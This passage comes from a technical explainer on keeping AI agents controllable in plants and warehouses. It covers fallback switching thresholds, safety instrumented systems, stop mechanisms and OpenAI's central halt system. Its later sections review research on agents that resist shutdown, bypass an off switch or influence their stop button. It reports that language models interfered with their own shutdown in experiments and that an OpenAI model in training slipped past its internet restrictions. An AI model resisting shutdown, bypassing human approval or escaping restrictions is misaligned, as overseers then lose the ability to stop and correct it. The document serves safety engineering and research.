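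The switching logic has to act well before the plant reaches a limit, because a plant can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 10 bar. At worst it rises by 0.3 bar a minute. The switching logic checks it every 5 minutes, and the fallback needs 4 minutes to stop a rise. The agent must lose control at

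10 − 0.3 × (5 + 4) = 7.3 bar.

If the pressure reads just below the 7.3 bar threshold, the agent stays in charge, and the pressure may reach almost 8.8 bar by the next check. The fallback then takes over, but the pressure keeps rising for another four minutes, to just under the 10 bar limit. An engineer who forgot to allow for the time between checks would set the threshold at 8.8 bar. The agent would then stay in charge at a reading of 8.7 bar, and the pressure could exceed the limit before the fallback started.

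*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method, in which engineers take the range from which the fallback can recover (here, up to 8.8 bar) and shrink it by the largest change possible in one time step (here, 1.5 bar).

The margin of 2.7 bar may prevent the agent from achieving much of its potential savings. Checking every minute would raise the threshold to 8.5 bar. Another option, suggested by Zheng and colleagues, is to base switching on how far the plant could move under the agent's proposed command. If that command could raise the pressure by at most 0.1 bar a minute until the next check, the threshold would be 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 8.3 bar. But this works only if the prediction is right. If the sensor might read 0.2 bar low, any of these thresholds would have to be 0.2 bar lower.

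Some controllers work well in practice but are too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance safety proof for a fallback controller. It proves that this version is safe too, and demonstrates it on groups of simulated robots and F-16 aircraft.

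The stock-ordering agent can also have a fallback, such as a fixed rule that buys 400 units. Deliveries take five days and the warehouse sells 40 units a day. If software checks once a day, the rule must place its order when stock plus goods on order falls to 40 × (5 + 1) = 240 units. The agent should already have reordered at 260, so the rule acts only if the agent has failed to. The rule protects the warehouse against running out, but it can't undo an order for 4,000 units that has already gone to the supplier. Likewise, no fallback controller could have restored PocketOS's database after the nine-second deletion. Irreversible commands like these need checks before they take effect, because Simplex is suited to harm that builds up gradually.

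### Google's data-centre cooling system

Google's cooling system is an early example of an agent with a fallback in a large commercial operation. It began in 2016 by making recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reports that the developers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how efficiently a data centre would run. Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could screen out recommendations that would break a limit.

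The headline figure of 40% less cooling energy came from a test at a live data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim because it had not been peer reviewed and outsiders could not reproduce it.

Google's operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. DeepMind reported that by August 2018 the system controlled cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, cloud software received the sensor readings, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose those that would use the least energy within the safety constraints. It checked the chosen actions against the operators' list of constraints and sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own list. Because the local check is separate, an error in the cloud software doesn't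 disable it.

DeepMind lists eight safety mechanisms:

- estimates of uncertainty, which rule out actions in which the agent has little confidence
- two-layer verification
- constant communication between the cloud and the data centre
- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state after a violation
- smooth transfer during a failover, to avoid sudden changes
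- conventional on-site rules as a backup
- human override, which takes precedence over the agent.

The monitoring, failover and backup rules resemble a Simplex arrangement, but as DeepMind describes it, the system switches to the backup after a constraint violation, whereas Simplex switches before one. Switching afterwards is safe only if the constraints are strict enough to leave the backup time to recover.

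Google also kept the agent within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, which DeepMind attributes to additional training data. The company's own figures compare the agent with the period before it took control, so changes in weather or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

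### Learned control since 2018

Later trials provide better evidence. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane. At each site, the agent and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. The agent used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat. The paper's authors work for the three companies involved.

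The building's management system could switch between its own rules and the agent, and it could change an unsafe action before passing it to the equipment. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It considered about 100,000 possible actions at a time and discarded any whose predicted readings, plus a margin for uncertainty, broke a limit. Such predictions can be wrong, and the agent sometimes exceeded the limits on sensor readings, about as often as the conventional controller did. The constraints on actions sometimes conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, so a fallback was necessary even when nothing had malfunctioned.

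Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The agent set fan speeds and valve openings directly. At first the operator let it run four of the 11 cooling units in a room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. The operator later extended its control to six units and then to all 11. The units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption. A company that helped fund the work has staff among the authors.

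The agent ran for over 2,000 hours without breaking a temperature limit. This is encouraging, but that is less than three months, and an agent that broke limits at random 13 times a year on average would still have about a 5% chance of breaking none in that time. The agent's own protection against overheating was largely a penalty in its reward. On a small test system with a stricter limit, two other learned controllers saved energy but let the air get too warm. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites research in which training an agent to imitate existing control and then correcting its unsafe actions prevented far more violations than penalties did.

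Commercial use is expanding. Phaidra (2026) reports that its agent reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers when the load on liquid-cooled servers rose suddenly. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending the agent across its liquid-cooled systems. These figures come from the vendor, and *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as in its early stages.

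### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it acts when the process reaches a dangerous limit. In the pressure example, it might close the feed valve at 10 bar, well below the pressure at which the vessel could burst. This automatic protective shutdown is called a trip. In OperAItor's simulated plant, the 11 protective functions that the agent couldn't override had the same role.

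IEC 61511 is the main standard for such systems in the process industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC (2003), published the first edition, and a second followed in 2016. The standard requires engineers to define the safe state for each safety function in advance. After a trip, the system normally has to hold the process in that state until someone resets it. People also need a way to trigger the shutdown independently of the system's logic, such as an emergency stop button.

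The standard calls for separating the safety system from ordinary control because a single fault could otherwise both create a danger and disable the protection against it. If the same computer regulated the pressure and triggered the safety shutdown, a crash could leave the feed valve open with nothing to close it.

Separation also limits how much equipment and software engineers have to prove safe. Under the standard, anything that could impair a safety function must meet the requirements for that function, including an agent that could change a trip point. Zheng and colleagues consider full verification of general-purpose AI models a remote technical prospect, so the practical solution is to prevent the agent from making such changes. It may still read information from the safety system, as long as this can't interfere with the protection.

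A safety system can be separate from the ordinary control system even when both are in the same cabinet. According to the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, older safety systems typically had no connection to ordinary control systems, but products that combine the two are increasingly common. Makers of these products run the safety and control functions on separate processors with different software. Engineers who connect an agent to such a product have to check that the agent has no indirect route to the safety functions.

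### What safety integrity levels mean

A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that acts only occasionally, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts often or continuously, it is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
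|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Suppose the pressure sensor fails on demand with a probability of 0.001, the logic with 0.0005 and the valve with 0.0035. Any of these failures would defeat the trip, so the trip's failure probability is about 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. Using a SIL 3 logic unit would not raise the function to SIL 3, because the valve alone is too likely to fail.

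The 2003 standard doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the requirements for safety systems. The same limit applies to an agent that is part of ordinary control. Showing even that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours are therefore too few to justify removing independent protection.

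### More demands on the same protection

An agent can make a plant more dangerous without touching its safety system. Each occasion on which the safety system has to act is called a demand. If demands are rare,

expected failures per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the pressure trip has a 0.005 probability of failing on each demand and faces one demand every ten years. The expected number of failures is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000 years. An agent then starts running the vessel at a higher pressure to save energy, and demands rise to one a year. The expected number of failures rises to 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 a year, or one in 200 years. The trip still meets SIL 2, but it is now expected to fail ten times as often. Restoring the original risk would require a failure probability of 0.0005, which means upgrading the trip to SIL 3.

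The agent's reward can make this look like an improvement. Suppose the higher pressure saves 30,000 euros a year and each trip costs 20,000 euros in lost production. The 0.9 additional trips a year cost 18,000 euros, which leaves a net gain of 12,000 euros. But if a failed trip would destroy the vessel and cause 50 million euros of damage, the extra 0.0045 failures a year add an expected cost of 225,000 euros. The plant's records would probably contain no such accident, so an agent that learns only from them would not learn to avoid one.

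Managers could miss the change too, because even at the higher rate there is a 95% chance of ten years without a failure. Trips are a much better warning, since there would be about ten in ten years instead of one. Transfers to the fallback should reveal the problem even earlier, because the pressure passes 7.3 bar before it reaches 10.

IEC 61511 requires engineers to record the demand rate they assumed when they designed a safety function, so operators can compare it with the actual number of trips. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also expects designers to consider how failures of ordinary control could increase the demands on protection. HSE classes a function as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. Above that rate, engineers must assess the function by its dangerous failures per hour instead of using the multiplication above.

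### Shared sensors and power

The calculation assumes that whatever causes a demand doesn't also disable the trip. Suppose the agent, the switching logic and the trip all use one pressure sensor, and one in 20 demands occurs because that sensor reads too low. In those cases, the agent lets the pressure rise, the fallback never takes over and the trip doesn't act. This fault alone causes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 failures a year, ten times the original total. IEC 61511 therefore restricts the use of shared devices and requires an analysis showing that the overall risk is acceptable.

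The effect of a power failure depends on what the safe state requires. A spring can close a feed valve when the electricity fails, which makes the process safe. HSE points out that protection that must keep operating, such as emergency cooling, depends heavily on its supplies. A server hall needs cooling for as long as its servers run, so the fallback controller, fans and pumps need backup power. A fallback that runs in the same cloud account as the agent could be lost at the same time as the agent.

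### Switching back and forth

Transferring control can itself disturb a plant. If the air in the server hall is at the agent's setpoint of 25°C when the fallback takes over with its standard setpoint of 22°C, the local controller's rule moves the valve from 40% to 70% at once. Lowering the setpoint gradually avoids the jump. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead proposes mixing the two controllers' commands and changing the weight given to each. Either method takes time, which engineers must include in the switching margin. If a gradual transfer added three minutes in the pressure example, the threshold would fall from 7.3 to 6.4 bar.

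*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the original Simplex design leaves the fallback in charge permanently after a switch. This is safe, but it may leave a useful agent unused after one brief disturbance. However, if the agent regained control of the vessel at 7.2 bar, it could raise the pressure and trigger the fallback again at the next check.

A separate threshold for returning control, such as 6.5 bar, would help here, as it would with the cooling-plant agent's outdoor temperature limit. A minimum period under the fallback would also help. Luo and colleagues ignored two hours of data after each handover, which suggests that a cooling plant can take that long to settle. If control switches to the fallback a third time in one day, engineers could also leave it there until a person has found the cause. Phan and colleagues retrain the learned controller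 after it has proposed something unsafe, so that it should need the fallback less often.

### Fallbacks that no longer work

A fallback that was adequate when tested may become inadequate as cooling equipment gets dirty, valves wear out and companies install more servers. If the pressure fallback comes to need 6 minutes instead of 4 and nobody updates the threshold of 7.3 bar, the pressure can reach 7.3 + 0.3 × (5 + 6) = 10.6 bar.

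Safety systems can also develop hidden faults. HSE explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous fault grows until the system is tested and any fault is repaired. Suppose a trip develops such faults at a rate of 0.01 a year. With a full test every year, each fault goes undetected for half a year on average, which gives the failure probability of 0.005 used above. If nobody tests the trip for five years, its average failure probability rises to about 0.025, and it no longer meets SIL 2.

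A successful agent can also make its fallback inadequate. Phaidra says that its steadier temperatures allow data centres to use warmer cooling water, which saves energy. Suppose the coolant limit is 45°C, and a sudden load makes the coolant overshoot by 5°C under conventional control but only 1°C under the agent. At a normal temperature of 38°C, either controller is safe. If the operator raises the normal temperature to 43°C, the coolant peaks at 44°C under the agent but at 48°C under the fallback, which exceeds the limit. The operator would then have to lower the temperature before switching the agent off.

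Sometimes the fallback is a person running the plant by hand. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in 10, or one time in 100 with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Operators who rarely run the plant themselves may lose the skill those figures depend on, and may also become slower. If an operator needed 10 minutes to stop the pressure rise, the agent would have to hand over control at 5.5 bar, which could be below the vessel's normal pressure.

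Regular use can reveal such problems before an emergency does. In the Trane trials, the conventional controller ran the plant every other day for a fair comparison, so operators would probably have noticed a fault in it within days. A company that wants to keep most of the agent's savings could run on the fallback one day a month, sometimes in hot weather under a heavy load, and have its operators practise taking over by hand.

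## Stopping an agent safely

A fallback controller can't work properly while the agent is still sending commands, so operators also need a reliable way to stop the agent. "Stopping" can mean halting the agent's decisions, halting the equipment, or undoing what the agent has begun, and each of these needs its own mechanism.

Suppose an operator switches off the cooling-plant agent after it has raised the setpoint to 25°C. The agent makes no more decisions, but the local controller keeps the server hall at 25°C. If the operator also halted the cooling equipment and the hall warmed by half a degree a minute, it would pass its 26°C limit after two minutes. The operator probably wants to switch off the agent, keep the pumps and fans running, and bring the setpoint gradually back to 22°C.

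The stock-ordering agent has no equipment to halt. Switching it off prevents new orders, but suppliers will still deliver everything it has already bought.

### Stop categories for machines

Safety standards for the electrical equipment of machines define three ways to stop a machine. The definitions in the table follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* for the European standard and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* for its US counterpart, NFPA 79. The vehicle examples are invented.

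| Category | How the machine stops | Example: a warehouse vehicle | Suitable for an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power to its actuators at once | The motor goes dead and spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels | Yes |
| 1 | It stops under control, then loses power | The motor slows the vehicle, then switches off | Yes |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps power | The vehicle waits at a junction, ready to move on | No |

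Category 0 depends on the fewest parts but gives up control of the movement. Cutting the power to a lifting magnet drops the load, and clamping a vehicle's wheels can throw boxes off it. Category 1 avoids this loss of control if the motor and its electronics still work. wenglor's *Stop Category* describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection, so the power goes off even if the braking has failed. It also explains that category 2 is for changes of operating mode and must not be used when there is danger, because the motor could start again.

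The European standard, as JVL quotes it in a motor manual, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and to override all other functions in every operating mode. A button that only sent the agent a request to stop could not meet that requirement, because the request would fail if the agent's software had crashed and might have to wait while a language model finished its answer. The button therefore needs its own circuit, which the agent cannot change, to the actuators' power supply.

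Even a well-designed emergency stop button is a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure", which means engineers should first reduce the risk by other means. In a warehouse, these might include barriers and vehicle speed limits.

### Stopping distance and delay

A vehicle keeps moving until the stop command takes effect, and then for as long as it takes to brake:

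stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

Suppose a warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres a second, reacts in half a second and slows by 1 metre a second every second. It stops after

2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 3 metres.

If the command comes over a network that adds a one-second delay, the vehicle travels another 2 metres and stops after 5. A person standing 4 metres ahead would be safe only without the delay. The vehicle should therefore detect obstacles and brake by itself, without waiting for a central computer. To stop within 3 metres despite the delay, it would have to drive at just under 1.4 metres a second.

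The network can also lose the command. A common remedy is for the control centre to send a "continue" signal several times a second and for the vehicle to brake when the signal stops arriving. If the vehicle waits a second before it treats the connection as lost, it again travels 2 metres further. A shorter wait reduces that distance but causes more needless stops when the network is slow.

### OpenAI's central halt

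For an agent that works in software, the delay translates into further actions. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system that tracks and stops jobs running on its models in research. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. If the stock-ordering agent served a large warehouse and placed 20 orders a minute, a halt of that length would let through

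20 × 35 ÷ 60 ≈ 12 further orders.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes a way to stop a job that uses an AI model. Each job receives an identification number, which it attaches to every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue before answering each request. To stop a job, Control Room marks its number as stopped, and the software then refuses the job's further requests.

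However, the job's own code keeps running. An ordering program cut off in this way would get no new decisions from the model but could still send orders it had already prepared. To prevent that, the company would also have to stop the program or block its access to suppliers.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains why OpenAI put the check outside the jobs. Many researchers write job code and change it often, so it is a poor place for critical protection. An emergency stop has its own circuit for much the same reason. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores, or caches, earlier permissions so that it can skip some checks. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

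If Control Room becomes unavailable, the models refuse all research requests. This mainly delays the research. If industry used the same design, a failure at one central service would switch off the agents at every site that used it.

The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an external chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. At 20 orders a minute, two and a half hours is 3,000 orders.

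A command limit can act much sooner because nobody has to notice the problem first. If the orders average 300 euros, the safety layer's limit of 5,000 euros a day blocks the agent after 16 orders, which takes 48 seconds.

### When stopping causes harm

Some equipment is more dangerous when it stops suddenly than when it keeps running. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that an abrupt halt can leave a physical system in an undefined or unsafe state. Emergency-stop rules allow for this. The sensor maker Leuze notes that a stop must cover the whole machine unless that would cause hazards. According to a European Commission document, the 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard did not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

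In a gas-fired furnace, the order of the shutdown steps matters. If the air fan stops while the fuel valve is open, unburnt gas can collect and explode when someone relights the burner. A chemical reactor may keep producing heat after its feed stops, so its cooling and often its stirrer must keep running. A nuclear reactor still gives off around 6% of its full-power heat output immediately after the chain reaction ends.

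Supply on a power grid has to match demand from moment to moment. If an agent controls batteries that are supplying 200 megawatts, disconnecting them all at once affects the grid much like the sudden loss of a power station. A car that stops in its lane on a fast road may be hit from behind.

Stopping a whole fleet at once can block escape routes, even if each vehicle is rarely in one. Suppose a warehouse has 40 vehicles and each spends 5% of its time in an escape route. If a fire alarm makes them all stop where they are, and their positions are independent, the chance that at least one blocks an escape route is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%. The warehouse needs a separate command that makes the vehicles clear the escape routes before they park. The emergency stop is still needed when a vehicle is about to hit someone, and it should halt the nearest vehicle at once.

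Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley call for "graceful degradation to simpler control modes", meaning that a system gives up functions in a planned order. The cooling-plant agent might first lose permission to raise the setpoint but keep permission to lower it. If the problem persisted, the fallback controller would take over. If that could not hold the temperature either, operators could move computing work to another site and shut down servers before turning off their cooling. Engineers have to decide in advance what triggers each step and how long it may take, because the hall could overheat before an orderly shutdown is complete.

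### Cutting off access and clearing the queue

Closing an agent's program may not stop any tasks it has scheduled or work it has passed to other agents. Revoking the credentials that these tasks and agents share can stop them all, even if nobody has a complete list of them.

However, revocation may take time to work. Many online services accept an access token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the ordering agent's token lasts an hour, a copy of the agent could place up to 1,200 more orders after the token is revoked. A five-minute token would reduce that to 100, but the agent would have to renew it more often. OpenAI's 35-second delay comes from a similar compromise between quick revocation and the number of checks.

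Revoking access too early can also interfere with a safe stop. If the account that places orders is the only one that can cancel them, blocking it leaves the orders in place. If the cooling plant's fallback uses the agent's login, revoking that login disables the fallback too. The fallback and the staff who clean up after a stop therefore need their own accounts.

Other commands may already be on their way. Suppose the cooling-plant agent requests 25°C and the network delays the message by two minutes. During the delay, an operator switches off the agent and sets 22°C. The late command could undo the operator's change. The safety layer's rule on recent human changes would block this command, but it would not help if the operator had switched off the agent without changing the temperature. A more general solution is to give every command an expiry time and the number of the agent's current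 session. When someone stops the agent, the safety layer closes that session and refuses any command that carries its number.

An agent may also stop after an order reaches the supplier but before the confirmation comes back. Sending the order again could duplicate it. If each order has a unique number, the supplier's software can recognise a repeat, and staff can check which orders arrived.

### Orders that need a compensating order

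A database can often roll back an unfinished change as though it had never happened. But an order that a supplier has accepted needs a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the order, such as a cancellation or return.

Suppose the stock-ordering agent placed 12 unwanted orders of 300 euros each before it stopped. Suppliers have not yet accepted seven of them, and cancelling those is free. Three suppliers have accepted and charge 10% to cancel, which comes to 90 euros. The last two orders are on a lorry, and returning them costs 15% of their value plus 60 euros each for transport, for a total of 210 euros. Undoing 3,600 euros' worth of orders costs 300 euros, and the cost rises as more lorries leave.

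Cancelling all the orders automatically could cause a different problem, because some may have been sensible. If an item's stock has fallen to its reorder level, cancelling its order could leave the warehouse with none. Staff have to compare each order with current stock and sales before deciding whether to cancel it.

Some actions, such as one that spoils a batch, have no compensating action. Before giving an agent a tool, its developers can record how to reverse each action the tool allows, how long reversal remains possible and what it costs.

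### Who may stop and restart the agent

In OpenAI's September incident, a reviewer saw the alert, but the company said there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped" (NDTV, *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). A default rule can resolve such doubts. For example, OpenAI expects its teams to pause a flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

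Thirty minutes would be too long for the fast ordering agent, which could place 600 orders in that time. Pausing it does little harm, so its owners could pause it first and investigate afterwards. In a plant where a stop is expensive or dangerous, the operator on shift should be able to hand control to the fallback without a manager's permission. A full shutdown follows its own procedure. Anyone in danger should be able to press the emergency stop.

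Restarting should require more authority than stopping, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. Releasing an emergency-stop button should only make a restart possible, and a person should then start the machine deliberately. Before restarting an agent, the person needs to know why it stopped and whether any old commands are still queued.

The agent also needs current information when it restarts. If buyers placed orders by hand during the stop, an agent that resumes from its old records may order the same goods again. It may also try to work through several hours of missed decisions at once. Lower limits for the first day after a restart would reduce the damage from both errors.

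### Learning from interruptions

An emergency stop that the agent cannot influence works regardless of what the agent has learned. Researchers have also studied whether an agent that can influence its emergency stop would have a reason to avoid being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time the robot goes out, it rains, and a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Counting only these rewards, an outdoor job is worth 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry. A learning agent might similarly find that it earns more by disabling its stop button.

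Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions and having the agent learn as if it will never be interrupted again. An agent is "safely interruptible" if, despite interruptions, its behaviour still approaches what would be best without them.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the long-term reward Q of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

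- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (Q of the action that actually comes next)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. Suppose going outside earns no immediate reward but leads to a state where carrying on is worth 10 and a forced stop is worth 0. Half of all trips end in a forced stop, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it always uses the value of the best available action. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If staying inside is worth 6, the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

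Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action the agent's own policy would choose, instead of the action forced by the interruption.

The proofs for these two methods assume a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. This assumption fails for a plant that the agent can permanently damage. The agent must also try every action repeatedly, which it can't do if people always interrupt it at the same point. The proofs therefore let the agent ignore some stop commands, but fewer over time. One permitted schedule obeys a command at step t with probability 1 − c ÷ log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, which would take the cooling-plant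 agent more than nine years at 288 decisions a day. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but gives it fewer chances to learn. An emergency stop must work every time, so the result is useful for routine interruptions during training, alongside an independent stop.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to methods that adjust the agent's policy directly, as many current ones do. Ignoring interruptions is sometimes the wrong aim. If maintenance stops the chillers every Tuesday at 2 a.m., for example, the cooling-plant agent should cool the hall beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions as an open problem.

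### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that a person's decision to stop it provides useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know exactly. It has three options:

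- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's goal is to maximise the value to the person. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

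where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, recounts an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user and thinks any value between −40 and 60 is equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the assistant is more confident and expects a value between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The incentive to ask therefore shrinks from 8 to 0.5.

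The confident assistant's smaller incentive to ask disappears when only a few replies are wrong. Suppose the assistant must follow the reply it receives, but a fraction e of replies are wrong because the user makes a mistake or the assistant mishears. For the uncertain assistant, asking is worth 18 − 26e, so it remains better than booking at once until about 31% of replies are wrong. For the confident assistant, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so booking at once becomes better when just over 1.2% of replies are wrong.

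Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, and that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of the human's utility, U, it has an incentive to bypass anyone who might choose wrongly. Designers can strengthen its incentive to wait for a human decision by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it then performs worse, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

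### Objections and other proposals

The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the available code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

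| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best strategy therefore bypasses the user half the time, even though both share the same goal and the user is perfectly rational.

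If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user only slightly more information sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. An approval screen for a plant agent should therefore show both the proposal and the readings behind it.

The original result also requires that asking carry no penalty. In the hotel example, the confident assistant would book at once if asking carried a penalty above 0.5, such as the risk of losing the room while waiting for a reply. A plant agent faces such a penalty whenever the operator takes ten minutes to answer.

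Neth also questions whether a real agent would always value information. Some rules for avoiding risk make an agent refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent may also refuse such information if it doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly, and perfect updating is too hard to compute in general. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Carey's related objection that an agent with wrong initial assumptions about people's values or rationality may resist correction even though it is uncertain.

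In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take it into account. Language models have interfered with their own shutdown in some experiments, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would do so when the result could be catastrophic.

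Researchers have trained simulated agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one motive for resisting shutdown. But Thorstad points out that such an agent passes up useful work that a longer run would allow.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off. A system that became capable enough to escape its restrictions would use that ability to shut itself down. Conitzer deliberately drops Thornley's condition that the agent should not cause its own shutdown, and acknowledges the risk that the system might first launch other powerful AI systems to make sure it stays off.

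## Human approval, monitoring and override

A stop button helps only if someone notices in time that the agent needs stopping. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation makes that harder. Designers of industrial plants, the paper's subject, often considered operators unreliable and tried to replace them with automation. Inner Airmanship (2018), an aviation site, quotes the two ironies that Bainbridge saw in this attitude. Designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble, and operators are left, often with little support, to do every task that the designers could not work out how to automate.

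Bainbridge describes two jobs that automation leaves to the operator: watching whether it is working, and taking over or calling a more experienced colleague when it isn't. Taking over requires manual skill, and finding the fault requires understanding the process. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use. The more reliable the automation, the less practice operators get, and the more unusual the situation is likely to be when they finally have to act.

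### Three forms of oversight

People can approve an agent's actions, monitor them or handle exceptions.

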